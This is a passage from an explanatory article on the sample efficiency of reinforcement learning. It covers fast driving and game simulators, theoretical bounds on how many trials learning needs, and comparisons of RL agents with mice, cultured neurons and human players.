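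Slow control code can also waste fast hardware. *SceneFactory* (2026), a driving simulator with detailed vehicle physics, processes observations, rewards and actions for 1,024 vehicles together in 78 milliseconds. A version that went through the vehicles one by one in Python took 5,683 milliseconds for a complete step.

Running everything on the GPU can work well, but so can splitting the work with the CPU. Wu and colleagues' simulator, also called TerraZero, runs traffic on the CPU and the neural network on the GPU. Traffic simulation suits a CPU because it involves many small decisions that differ from car to car. The two processors exchange data through shared memory, and using 16-bit numbers halves the amount they move.

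For very small problems, a program can avoid simulating individual episodes. *Exact Fast Batch Simulation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xue and Zheng, 2026) describes a method that draws only the totals. If a million episodes start in the same state, the method randomly draws how many of them take each action, then how many of those reach each next state. The totals have exactly the same probabilities as if each episode had been simulated separately, but the amount of computation no longer grows with the number of episodes. The method requires known probabilities of moving between states, a policy that stays fixed during the batch, and few enough states to list in a table.

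### From millions of steps per second to 33

High simulation throughput can also help outside games, for example in driving. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) introduces Gigaflow, a simulator that runs 38,400 worlds on eight GPUs, with up to 150 vehicles in each. One network controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian. Each has its own destination and driving style, which the others can't see.

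Gigaflow simulates and learns from 4.4 billion steps an hour, counting one step for each road user. A full run takes under ten days and covers just over a trillion steps, or 1.6 billion kilometres and 9,500 years of driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put the cost below $5 per million kilometres, so the whole run costs less than $8,000.

| Simulator | Hardware | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
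| Generals.io, new simulator | One GPU | 42.8 million |
| TerraZero, driving | Eight GPUs | 2.8 million |
| CRESSim-Neo, cart and pole | One GPU | 2.03 million |
| TerraZero, driving | One GPU | 1.3 million |
| Gigaflow, driving, including learning | Eight GPUs | 1.2 million |
| PufferDrive, driving | One GPU | 745,000 |
| CRESSim-Neo, soft bodies | One GPU | Under 9,000 |
| Generals.io, old simulator | 64 processor threads | 8,800 |
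| BEHAVIOR, household robot | One GPU | About 33 |

These figures come from different hardware and different ways of counting, so only the large gaps mean much. Even the figures for a single program vary widely, as they do for GPUDrive, another driving simulator. *SceneFactory* cites a peak of 2.3 million steps per second for GPUDrive when parked cars are counted, and 200,000 to 500,000 in training when only the cars the policy controls are counted. Wu and colleagues, who work for a company that develops TerraZero, measured 22,000 in their own set-up. They also ran the tests behind the PufferDrive figure. Their comparison lists Gigaflow at 530,000 steps per second, less than half the rate implied by 4.4 billion an hour.

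TerraZero is only 2.2 times as fast on eight GPUs as on one, possibly because all eight share the CPUs that run the traffic.

In the two CRESSim-Neo results, the soft-body simulation is more than 200 times slower than the cart-and-pole simulation because its physics is more complex. In the cart-and-pole task, the program moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and each of the 8,192 copies contains two rigid parts. A soft body such as living tissue consists of many connected particles, and the simulator has to calculate how each one pulls on its neighbours.

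BEHAVIOR is a yearly competition in which a simulated two-armed robot does household tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. The simulator has to model the objects the robot handles and draw the views from its three cameras. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) evaluated their robot with six copies of the simulator on one GPU. The six ran at a combined 1.11 times real time, so each was more than five times slower than the real world. The competition's recordings have about 30 frames per second, so the combined speed was roughly 33 steps per second. Their main policy learned from 20,000 recorded human demonstrations.

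The next table shows how long self-play would take at that speed. The first two columns come from Gigaflow, where Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the cars at several points in training. In the first four rows, several lanes have to merge into one on a blocked motorway. In the last row, three streams of traffic merge without traffic lights.

| Steps of training | What the cars can do | Time in Gigaflow | Time at 33 steps per second |
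|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | Leave their lanes and crash | 82 seconds | 35 days |
| 1 billion | Drive forward and sometimes change lanes | 14 minutes | 11 months |
| 10 billion | Sometimes merge from the far lane | 2.3 hours | 9.5 years |
| 100 billion | Merge every time | 23 hours | 95 years |
| 1 trillion | Merge three streams reliably | 9.5 days | 950 years |

The last column shows that a learner running at 33 steps per second would take nearly a year to reach a stage that Gigaflow passes in a quarter of an hour. A thousand GPUs would cut the 950 years to about one, at a thousand times the rental cost per hour. These times aren't a forecast for BEHAVIOR, because household tasks might need more or fewer steps than driving.

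### When the network is the bottleneck

A faster simulator stops helping once simulation takes up little of the training time. In the Generals.io project, one round of training on a single GPU collected 262,144 frames and took about nine seconds. Simulation took roughly a tenth of a second, and the network took nearly all the rest. Simulating the same frames with the old simulator would have taken 30 seconds. The new simulator is thousands of times faster on its own, but it made each round only about four times faster. Speeding it up further could save only about 1% of the time per round.

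Straka and colleagues' final agent trained on about 41 billion frames. The old simulator would have needed 54 days to produce them, while the new one, at its top speed, could produce them in 16 minutes on one GPU. The full training run took seven days on four GPUs.

The gap between simulation speed and training speed is especially large on older hardware. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) reports that PufferDrive alone runs at over a million steps per second, but that training on an inexpensive GPU runs at about 46,000. A training run of 1.5 billion steps took nine hours, and simulation took up less than half an hour of that.

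When a simulator generates experience this quickly, training on only part of it can make sense. Three of the projects rank their samples by advantage, which measures how much better or worse an action turned out than the network predicted. A car driving straight along an empty road produces an advantage near zero, and the network learns almost nothing from it. Gigaflow discards up to 80% of its samples for this reason, and the Generals.io agent discards 75%.

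Straka and colleagues tested the effect by training 20 agents for 24 hours each. The agents that trained on selected samples finished 150 to 250 Elo points above those that trained on all samples. The two groups were about equally strong after the same number of frames, so the gain came from fitting more rounds into the 24 hours. In Stratego, the same method made each round 2.5 times faster. It also reduced the number of steps needed, for reasons Sokota and colleagues could not fully explain.

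In AlphaZero-style chess, the network is the bottleneck because every move requires hundreds of network evaluations, while updating the board takes very little work. Braun therefore concentrated on making the evaluations faster. In one test, better software raised the speed from 60,000 to 99,000 positions per second, and eight-bit arithmetic raised it to 135,000. Training also began with a smaller network, which was fast enough to produce many games while the program was still learning basic chess.

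Saving work in one part of the system may not save time overall. Braun tested a method that removed about 14% of the simulations by ending some searches early. The training cycle became only 3% shorter, because games and network updates already ran at the same time and the updates still had to finish.

### What simulators give up for speed

A game simulator can be exact as well as fast. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 ranked human games in their simulator and compared every turn with the official game. The boards matched in every cell until the final capture, when the official game adds that turn's new units and the simulator does not.

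Driving simulators get much of their speed by leaving things out. PufferDrive and GPUDrive have no traffic lights and only one type of road user. Many simulators also use a kinematic bicycle model, which calculates a car's path from its speed and steering angle as if it had two wheels that never slip. This approximation is reasonable in ordinary driving but poor on ice. Gigaflow trains on variations of eight artificial maps, which, as Wu and colleagues point out, contain no construction zones or jaywalking pedestrians.

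The largest omission is vision. A real car has to work out where everything is from cameras and other sensors, while a car in these simulators is given that information as a list. *Pictura* (2026), a study of self-play from camera views, notes that few if any on-board sensors could supply the information that Gigaflow's agents receive. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues add random errors to some observations and hide some vehicles, but the network never receives images.

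Gigaflow's policy beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them or on human driving data. On one benchmark, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. In the Gigaflow simulator, the policy averaged three million kilometres between incidents.

These results show that a policy can handle maps and drivers that were not in its training, but not that it can handle real sensors, because the benchmarks are also simulations and supply lists of objects rather than sensor data. The result may also be hard to reproduce. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt with PufferDrive in which the policies did not reach Gigaflow's performance. Transferring skills from simulation to real machines is a separate problem, which robotics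 researchers have studied in most detail.

Some newer simulators restore part of what the fast ones left out by drawing a simplified camera view. *Pictura* describes one that draws this view on the GPU, with boxes for cars and lines for lanes but no textures or lighting. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses Gigapixel, which makes a similar compromise. Networks that process images are larger and slower to train, so the paper's method replaces reinforcement learning with DAgger, in which a learner acts for itself and then copies what an expert would have done in the situations it reached. DAgger needs fewer steps than trial and error, but it requires an expert to copy.

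## Why does reinforcement learning need so many trials?

Reinforcement learning needs many trials for three main reasons. An agent has to find a reward before it can learn from one (exploration), work out which of its actions earned the reward (credit assignment), and apply what it has learned to states it hasn't seen (generalisation).

Supervised and reinforcement learning both have to generalise, but supervised learning starts with a fixed set of examples, while a reinforcement learning agent produces its own. *Towards Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that every change to the policy changes which states the agent visits, so the agent has to keep collecting new samples.

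### Searching for the first reward

The standard example of an exploration problem is the combination lock, which *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces back at least to Koenig and Simmons. Suppose a lock has 20 positions in a row, with two actions at each. One action leads to the next position, and the other ends the attempt. The agent gets a reward of 1 for passing the last position and nothing before that.

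An agent that acts at random needs an average of 2²⁰ attempts, or about a million, to open the lock. Each attempt lasts about two steps, for a total of about 2.1 million environment steps. Every extra position doubles the number of attempts, so a lock with 40 positions would need about a trillion.

The agent learns nothing from its failures if all its values start at 0. Each failed attempt returns a reward of 0, which is what the agent predicted, so the temporal-difference error is 0 and no value changes.

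An agent that remembers what it has tried does far better, because it can repeat the actions that got it furthest and then try a new one. At worst, it fails once at each position and opens the lock on its 21st attempt, after 230 steps.

This works only because the agent can see at once that it has gone wrong. Suppose instead that every episode lasts 20 steps, with two possible actions at each step, and that wrong actions lead to new positions that look as promising as the right ones. There are then about a million possible endings, and only one has a reward. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) uses this kind of task to prove a limit for all learning algorithms. With A actions and H steps per episode, some task requires about H × Aᴴ/2 steps of training for an even chance of finding the best policy. For two actions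 and 20 steps, that is about 10.5 million steps.

Experiments with simulated combination locks show the same difficulty. In *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019), random actions reached the reward of a 20-step lock about once in a million attempts. The Atari algorithm DQN did best on these locks when it took almost no random actions. PPO eventually did reasonably well when given a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

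### What restarting adds

An agent that can start from any position can solve the original lock backwards. It starts at position 20 and tries both actions, one of which earns the reward. It then starts at position 19, where the correct action leads to position 20, now valued at 1. Each position takes at most two runs of one step, so the whole lock takes at most 40 runs.

An agent that can restart only from positions it has already reached can't begin at the end, but it can still work forwards in at most 40 steps if it returns to its furthest position after each mistake.

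| Learner | Attempts or runs | Environment steps |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at random from the start | 1.05 million on average | 2.1 million on average |
| Remembers its actions, always begins at the start | At most 21 | At most 230 |
| Restarts from the furthest position reached | At most 21 | At most 40 |
| Restarts from any position and works backwards | At most 40 | At most 40 |

*The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) calls a simulator "local" if the learner can return only to states it has already visited. A generative model, or global simulator, lets the learner try any action in any state. The physical world offers neither kind of access, because after a robot drops a cup, nobody can return every joint and object to its exact earlier position and speed.

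Restarting has already helped in games. Go-Explore returns to promising states and explores from there. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) reports that it beat the best agents trained without restarts by a wide margin on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards. AlphaZero's search also restarts from the current position for every simulation. But *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) notes that most algorithms don't use the ability to restart. They treat the simulator as a faster version of the real world.

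How much restarting helps with exploration depends on what the agent learns. Mhammedi and colleagues proved that a local simulator can keep the number of episodes manageable for an agent choosing among candidate value functions. The proof assumes that one of the candidates is correct and that the states different policies reach overlap enough. The agent returns to a state, samples what follows several times, and checks whether a candidate's predictions are consistent from one step to the next. A policy doesn't include predictions to check, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved that an agent choosing among policies can still need an impractical number of episodes, even if the best policy is one of the candidates.

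### Finding which action earned the reward

Once an agent has found rewards, it can use a policy gradient to make the actions that led to them more likely. Let θ be the policy's weights, π(a | s) the probability of action a in state s, and R(τ) the total reward in an episode τ. The goal is to increase the average reward:

J = Σ p(τ) R(τ)

The sum covers all possible episodes, and p(τ) is the probability of each. The gradient, written ∇, is the direction of change in θ that increases J fastest. Only p(τ) depends on θ, and ∇p equals p × ∇log p, so

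∇J = Σ p(τ) R(τ) ∇log p(τ)

The probability of an episode is the product of the policy's probabilities for each action and the environment's probabilities for each new state. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms don't depend on θ, so their gradients are zero, which leaves

∇J = average of R(τ) × [∇log π(a₁ | s₁) + … + ∇log π(a_H | s_H)]

The agent can estimate this by playing some episodes and averaging the results, without knowing how the environment works. Each term in the brackets is the change in the weights that would make one action more likely.

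The formula multiplies every term by the reward for the whole episode, including the terms for actions that had no effect on that reward. The terms for these irrelevant actions average out to zero over many episodes, but they add noise in any one episode.

For example, suppose an agent chooses left or right at each step with equal probability, and one weight controls the choice at every step. Each step's gradient term is +0.5 for right and −0.5 for left. The reward is 1 if the first action is right and 0 otherwise, so later actions don't affect it. The true gradient is 0.25 for any episode length, but the estimate gets noisier as episodes get longer.

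| Steps per episode | Standard deviation of one episode's estimate | Episodes needed for a typical error of 10% | Environment steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1,900 | 19,000 |
| 100 | 3.53 | 19,900 | 1.99 million |

If the agent knew that only the first action mattered, it would need 100 episodes, whatever their length. It needs the other 19,800 in the last row because it doesn't know this.

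*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) proves that if the total reward stays between 0 and 1, the variance of the gradient estimate (the square of its standard deviation) is at most C × H, where H is the episode length and C is a limit on the average squared size of each action's term. In the paper's control tasks, the true gradient also grew with episode length, which offsets some of the noise. The noise can grow faster if longer episodes bring larger total rewards, and *Ranking Policy Gradient* (2019) gives a bound that grows with H². The problem also occurs in language models. *TIC-GRPO* (2025) constructs cases in which the variance of GRPO, a common training method, grows at least in proportion to the length of the response.

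One way to reduce the noise is to subtract the average reward before multiplying. In the 100-step example this halves the variance, and 9,900 episodes are enough. Another way is to credit each reward only to the actions that came before it. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) proves that with discounting, this keeps the variance below a fixed limit for episodes of any length. But the limit grows with 1/(1 − γ)³, where γ is the discount factor, so it is high for an agent that values distant rewards. This second method helps little in a game like chess, where the only reward comes after the last move.

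### How many samples the theory requires

Theorists ask how many samples a learner needs to find a good policy in the hardest task of a given size. In the simplest version, the learner can query a simulator at any state. It tries every action in every state equally often, estimates the probabilities of what follows, and calculates the best policy for the estimated task. The number of samples it needs is of order

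SA log(SA/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and δ the acceptable probability of failure. Each reward is between 0 and 1, so the total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − γ). The policy's total may be up to ε below the best possible.

With 1,000 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this gives 10 billion samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. That is a million samples for each action in each state to find a policy within 1 point of the best on a scale from 0 to 100.

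The formula contains ε² because halving a random error takes four times as many samples. The cube of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the length of the task. With γ at 0.99, roughly 100 steps matter, and small errors at each step add up. A crude calculation assumes that the outcome of each action could change the total by 100 points, which gives 1/(1 − γ)⁴. Outcomes can't be that uncertain at every step, because the total can't exceed 100. Allowing for this removes a factor of 100, which reduces the fourth power to a cube.

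Azar and Munos (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, proved a bound of this form for estimating the values of actions. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, proved that the same number of samples is enough to find a policy at any level of accuracy. They also found a gap in an earlier proof that no method could use fewer samples, and gave a new proof for methods that fix the number of samples for each action in advance.

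The two limits grow at the same rate, but their constants differ greatly. In the example, with a 10% chance of failure, Zurek and Chen's theorems imply that 200 trillion samples are always enough and that some tasks require at least 1.3 million. The 10 billion figure is therefore a guide to how the requirement grows, but a poor forecast for any particular task.

Using many samples doesn't always require much computation. In this example, Zhang and colleagues' method draws only totals, so it would need 10,000 sets of totals instead of 10 billion separate samples.

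### The cost of an opponent

In self-play, the result of an action also depends on what the opponent does. Theorists study this in two-player zero-sum Markov games, where both players act at every step and one side's gain is the other's loss. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, proved that a model-based method needs a number of episodes of order

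H³SAB/ε²

apart from logarithms. A and B are the numbers of actions available to the two players, and H is again the number of steps per episode. Here ε limits how much the players could gain, added together, if each switched to the best response to the other. The bound for a single player is H³SA/ε², so an opponent with 10 actions makes learning 10 times as expensive. With 1,000 states, 10 actions each, 100 steps and ε = 1, the bound is 100 billion episodes.

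Model-free methods originally needed more episodes in long games because they wasted data. They estimate the value of an action from the estimated values of the states that follow, and those estimates keep changing during training. Early samples reflect outdated estimates, so in a game of H steps the standard update uses only about the latest 1/H of the samples, or 1% in a 100-step game.

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2023) fixed this in *Improving Sample Efficiency of Model-Free Algorithms for Zero-Sum Markov Games* by splitting the estimate in two. Their method uses all the data to estimate a reference value that rarely changes, and only recent data to estimate the small difference from it. This gives the same sample complexity as the model-based method, H³SAB/ε².

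Some model-free methods need a number of episodes that grows with A + B instead of AB, which matters when both players have many actions. If each has 200, AB is 40,000 and A + B is 400. Liu and colleagues found that their method needed fewer episodes than the best of these at the time when the smaller of A and B was well below H³, which is a million in a 100-step game. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (2022) shows that a learner can get both the A + B scaling and the better dependence on H if it has a simulator it can query at any state.

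Games that require bluffing or other random choices are harder to learn. In *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, Abe, Ariu and Wang (2026) studied games with a single simultaneous move and unknown, noisy payoffs. They added up how exploitable the players were in each round of self-play. Over n rounds, the total grows in proportion to √n if the equilibrium requires random choices, but only to log n if each player has one best action. For a million rounds, √n is 1,000 and log n is about 14.

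None of these results predicts how many games AlphaZero needs, because they assume a learner that isn't given the rules and must learn about each state separately. AlphaZero is given the rules, and its network generalises between positions.

### Carrying lessons to new states

Go has far too many positions for a program to learn about each one separately. The program has to describe positions by features they share, such as the number of stones in a group, and apply what it learns about a feature to every position that has it.

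In supervised learning, knowing the right features can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. If the right answer is a weighted sum of d known features, d suitable noise-free examples are enough to find the weights. Reinforcement learning has no such guarantee, even with a simulator. In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) studied tasks in which the value of every action under the best policy is exactly such a weighted sum. They proved that the number of simulator queries needed can still grow exponentially with d or with episode length, whichever gives the smaller number.

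The hardest tasks in earlier work have an enormous number of actions, and near the end of an episode the best action is only slightly better than the rest. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) covers the case where the best action is always clearly better. The number of samples needed is then manageable if the learner can query a simulator at any state, but it can still be exponential without such a simulator.

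In the task behind this second result, the agent learns something useful only by finding the single best action or by surviving to the last step. Any action except the best one ends the episode at least half the time, so an agent that hasn't found the best action has at most about a one in a million chance of surviving 20 steps, as in the combination lock. A simulator lets the agent start at the last step, so it doesn't have to survive the earlier ones.

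Even when few samples are enough, the computation may be impractical. Some algorithms can solve a related problem with a manageable number of samples. In *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023) proved, under a standard assumption about which problems are hard for computers, that the computing time for this problem must grow exponentially with the number of features and the episode length.

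### Why many real tasks are easier

The worst-case bounds come from tasks that theorists designed to be hard. Many real tasks give partial rewards along the way or let the agent recover from most mistakes. In such tasks, an agent can often tell a good action from a bad one by trying each one and acting at random afterward, because the good action still leads to a higher average reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested how common this is in 155 environments without randomness: 67 based on Atari games, 55 on Procgen games and 33 on small grid worlds. They listed every state in each environment, up to tens of millions, to calculate the best policy exactly. To make this possible, they limited episodes to between 10 and 200 steps.

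In 104 of the 155 environments, the best policy was to choose the action that gave the highest average reward when all later actions were random. PPO found the best policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

The effective horizon extends this idea to environments where the agent has to look further ahead. An algorithm called GORP tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with m random rollouts, and keeps the first action of the best sequence. It then does the same for the next step. This takes H² × Aᵏ × m environment steps. The effective horizon, h, combines k and m into one number, so the total becomes H² × Aʰ. It is roughly the number of steps the agent must search exhaustively.

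In the combination lock, the effective horizon h is about as long as the whole episode. In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, h is at most 10.2. The worst-case bound for Freeway is about 10²⁵ steps, while the bound based on the effective horizon is about 180 million. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million steps, so even the lower bound of the two is more than 100 times too high.

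Laidlaw and colleagues compared several bounds with the number of steps PPO and DQN needed. In the table, a correlation of 1 means a bound ranks the environments perfectly by difficulty. The last column shows the factor by which the bound is typically wrong.

| Predictor | Correlation with PPO | Correlation with DQN | Typical error for PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 0.24 | 0.15 | 72 billion times |
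| Time to try everything at random | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6.3 million times |
| Bound for systematic exploration | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 times |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 times |
| Steps the other algorithm needed | 0.77 | 0.77 | 2.3 times |

The effective horizon ranked environments about as well as PPO's and DQN's results predicted each other. In 86% of environments, it correctly predicted whether PPO would succeed at all, compared with 61% for always guessing success. It was less accurate at predicting how extra rewards along the way would change the number of steps needed, with correlations of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN.

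A follow-up study, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), added randomness by repeating the agent's previous action 25% of the time. It replaced GORP with SQIRL, which explores at random and uses a neural network to generalise from the results. SQIRL solved 69 of the 155 environments, compared with 96 for PPO, 76 for DQN and 26 for GORP. It solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those that neither solved. This suggests that PPO and DQN often succeed for the same reason as SQIRL, although the researchers tuned SQIRL's settings separately for each environment.

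The effective horizon also helps explain why the Generals.io agent began training with the two bases close together, where random play could show which moves helped. But nobody can use the effective horizon to forecast how many trials a large new task will need, because calculating it requires a complete table of the environment. The original version also leaves out generalisation, so it can overestimate the difficulty of a task in which what the agent learns in one state applies to many others.

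## How much experience do people and animals need for the same tasks?

People usually need far less experience than reinforcement learning agents that start from scratch. After a minute or two with a new game, a person may play as well as such an agent does after hours or days of play. The best pretrained models have closed this gap in small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover, and in September 2026 one such model needed fewer actions than a typical person.

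Animal researchers usually count rewards or trials instead of environment steps. The two counts can differ greatly, since a mouse may take a thousand steps through a maze while earning ten rewards.

### Mice in a labyrinth

In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (2021), Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues gave mice access to a dark maze for a night and left them alone. The maze had 63 T-junctions and 64 dead ends. A port in one dead end released a drop of water when a mouse poked it, then stayed dry for 90 seconds. The shortest route from the entrance to the port required six correct decisions in a row, each among three options, so a mouse choosing at random would take it about once in 729 tries.

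All ten thirsty mice in the experiment found the port within 2,000 seconds. Their first trips there from the entrance sometimes took hundreds of moves from one junction to the next. After about ten rewards, they made wrong turns at roughly a third of the initial rate. Late in the night, about 75% of trips to the port had no wrong turns.

Each mouse made about 2,000 decisions an hour and began to take perfect routes within the first hour, so learning the route took roughly 1,000 to 2,000 environment steps. A program that turned at random would need about 1,300 steps on average just to find the port once. The mice searched more efficiently, making about 83 visits to dead ends, counting repeats, to see half of the 64, while the random program would make about 139.

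The mice learned the way out even faster. On their first trip into the maze, most went to a dead end and then ran straight back to the exit, often by a different route.

Mice learn much more slowly in many standard laboratory tasks. In one, a mouse turns a small steering wheel to show whether a light appeared on the left or the right. Rosenberg and colleagues compare the two tasks by how much information the correct choices contain. A choice between two options contains one bit, and six choices among three options contain 6 × log₂ 3, or 9.5 bits.

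| | Labyrinth | Steering wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Information learned | 9.5 bits | 1 bit |
| Rewards needed | About 10 | About 5,000 |
| Time needed | About an hour | 3 to 6 weeks |

Even after all that training, a mouse using a steering wheel gets only about two-thirds of the way from chance to a perfect score. The same species can therefore seem to learn very quickly or very slowly, depending on the task. This may be partly because mice live in tunnels in the wild.

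Rosenberg and colleagues didn't train a reinforcement learning agent in this maze, so we can't tell from their experiment whether mice learn it faster than an agent would. The maze has only 127 positions, few enough for an agent to store a value for each in a table.

The same laboratory later tested mice in a three-dimensional labyrinth that could be rearranged. *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus* (Zheng, Guimarães et al., 2026) reports that the mice solved a complex route within a few rewards. Mutant mice lacking both the neocortex and hippocampus also learned it, but took longer because they explored less efficiently.

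### Neurons in a dish

DishBrain connects living neurons to a simplified version of Pong, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to hit a ball. About a million human or mouse neurons grow on a chip covered in electrodes. The ball's position determines which of eight electrodes stimulates the cells and how fast it pulses. The cells' electrical activity in other areas of the chip moves the paddle up or down. After a hit, the cells receive a brief, regular stimulus. After a miss, they receive four seconds of random stimulation, followed by a four-second pause.

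Kagan and colleagues introduced the system in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022) and reported "apparent learning within five minutes". In *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025), Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues compared the cells with the reinforcement learning algorithms DQN, PPO and A2C, which learns both a policy and a value function. A culture played about 69 rallies in a 20-minute session, so each algorithm trained for 70 rallies. The researchers repeated the training with 150 sets of random starting weights.

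The cultures improved more within a session than the algorithms did and had longer rallies in the last 15 minutes. This held whether the algorithms received an image of the game, the positions of the ball and paddle, or only the ball's position.

The differences were small, however, and neither the cells nor the algorithms played well. An earlier version of the paper, *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency* (2024), lists averages of 0.85 for the human cells, 0.78 for A2C and 0.69 for DQN over the last 15 minutes, apparently in hits per rally. If every ball is equally hard to hit, the cells hit about 46% of balls, A2C 44% and DQN 41%.

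The result also depends on stopping after 70 rallies. When Khajehnejad and colleagues trained the algorithms for tens of thousands of rallies, all three overtook the cultures. The cultures were therefore more sample-efficient at reaching a very low level of skill, but the experiment doesn't show that they could ever reach a higher one.

The choice of algorithms also favoured the cells. The comparison used DQN, A2C and PPO, which are standard methods, but others learn from fewer steps, and it included no agent with a learned world model. In the two versions without images, the algorithms' networks had no hidden layers, which limited them to very simple policies.

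The 24 cultures played an average of about 11 sessions each, while every algorithm run started untrained. Any learning the cells retained from earlier sessions would have given them an advantage, though probably a small one, because the human cells played no better than the algorithms at the start of their sessions. Several of the researchers work for Cortical Labs, the company that developed DishBrain.

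Other scientists objected to the language of the 2022 paper. Thirty of them signed Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues' *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (2023), which describes a widespread negative reaction among scientists. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre found the work important but described the cells' behaviour as "simple" circuit responses. These criticisms addressed the claims of intelligence and sentience, and came before the 2025 comparison with algorithms.

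### People and agents at arcade games

The best-known early comparison between people and deep reinforcement learning used Atari games. In 2015, DQN's developers compared it with a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. DQN played each game for 38.5 days, about 460 times as long, and reached at least 75% of the tester's score on 29 of 49 games. Later agents have learned many of these games from much less play.

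In *PlayTrain*, Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026) made a more recent comparison, using games written by a language model. Twenty people played eight games for 100 seconds each and were told only how the controls worked. The researchers then trained PPO and IMPALA, another model-free method, from scratch on the same games and measured how many steps each took to match the people's average score.

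| Game | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|
| flappy_bird | 1 million steps | Did not match people |
| coinrun | Did not match people | 81 million steps |
| caveflyer | Did not match people | Did not match people |
| VVVVVV | Did not match people | Did not match people |

On each of the other four games, at least one of the algorithms matched the people's average.

If the games ran at 60 frames a second, the usual rate for their drawing library, a hundred seconds is about 6,000 steps. PPO would then have needed about 170 times as much play as each person had on flappy_bird, and IMPALA about 13,500 times as much on coinrun.

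The agents still needed little time. At the average speeds Truong and colleagues report for a machine with four data-centre GPUs, PPO takes about 15 seconds to run a million steps, and IMPALA takes about four minutes to run 81 million. PPO could therefore match the human players on flappy_bird in less time than they spent playing it.

The people's average includes their first attempts, which makes it easier for the agents to match. But the agents used the same settings for every game, and tuning the settings for each game might have reduced the number of steps they needed. Truong and colleagues present the comparison as an illustration of their software, and the sample of 20 people is small.

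### Learning the rules of unfamiliar games

*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared people with a wider range of learners, using games whose rules the player has to work out. The human data come from 32 adults who played in a brain scanner. Each person played six games of nine levels, with 60 seconds per level. A level restarted after every win or loss, and the next one began when the time ran out, whether or not the person had won.

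The games take place on a grid of coloured squares, and the colours don't show what the objects do. In the game the researchers call Zelda, players have to discover that they must carry one object, a key, to another, a door, while avoiding creatures that kill them. Later levels require up to three keys or have doors that move. In other games, players push boxes into holes, chase birds or guide creatures to safety.

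All 32 people played the same five games. The sixth was Plaque Attack for 11 people and Avoid George for the other 21, making seven different games in total. The paper refers to twelve because the researchers count each group's six games separately.

Four kinds of learner played the same games:

- DDQN, an improved version of DQN, is model-free and learned from scratch.
- EfficientZero V2 also learned from scratch, but it trains a world model and plans with it by tree search.
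- EMPA is a Bayesian agent. It keeps track of which possible rules fit what it has seen, then plans with a simulator that follows the likeliest ones. Its designers gave it the list of possible kinds of rule.
- Eight reasoning models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families learned in context. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer.

The reasoning models received a text description of each position, with the colour and location of every object, along with their own earlier moves and reasoning. In the main test, the prompt also described how grid games generally work and gave hints about discovering rules.

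Botos and colleagues measured learning speed by the number of steps a player took to first win a level, including the steps in failed attempts. If a player loses after 30 steps, loses again after 25 and then wins in 20, the total is 75.

They then measured how far each learner's step counts were from people's. With both sets of counts sorted from smallest to largest, the distance is the average difference between the logarithms of values at the same rank, such as the two medians. A learner that took ten times as many steps as people at every rank would have a distance of 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. The last column below converts each distance into a ratio, assuming natural logarithms, which fit the paper's other figures.

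| Learner | Distance from people | Typical ratio of steps |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero V2 | 3.22 | 25 |
| DDQN | 3.07 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.65 | 1.9 |
| EMPA | 0.49 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.28 | 1.3 |

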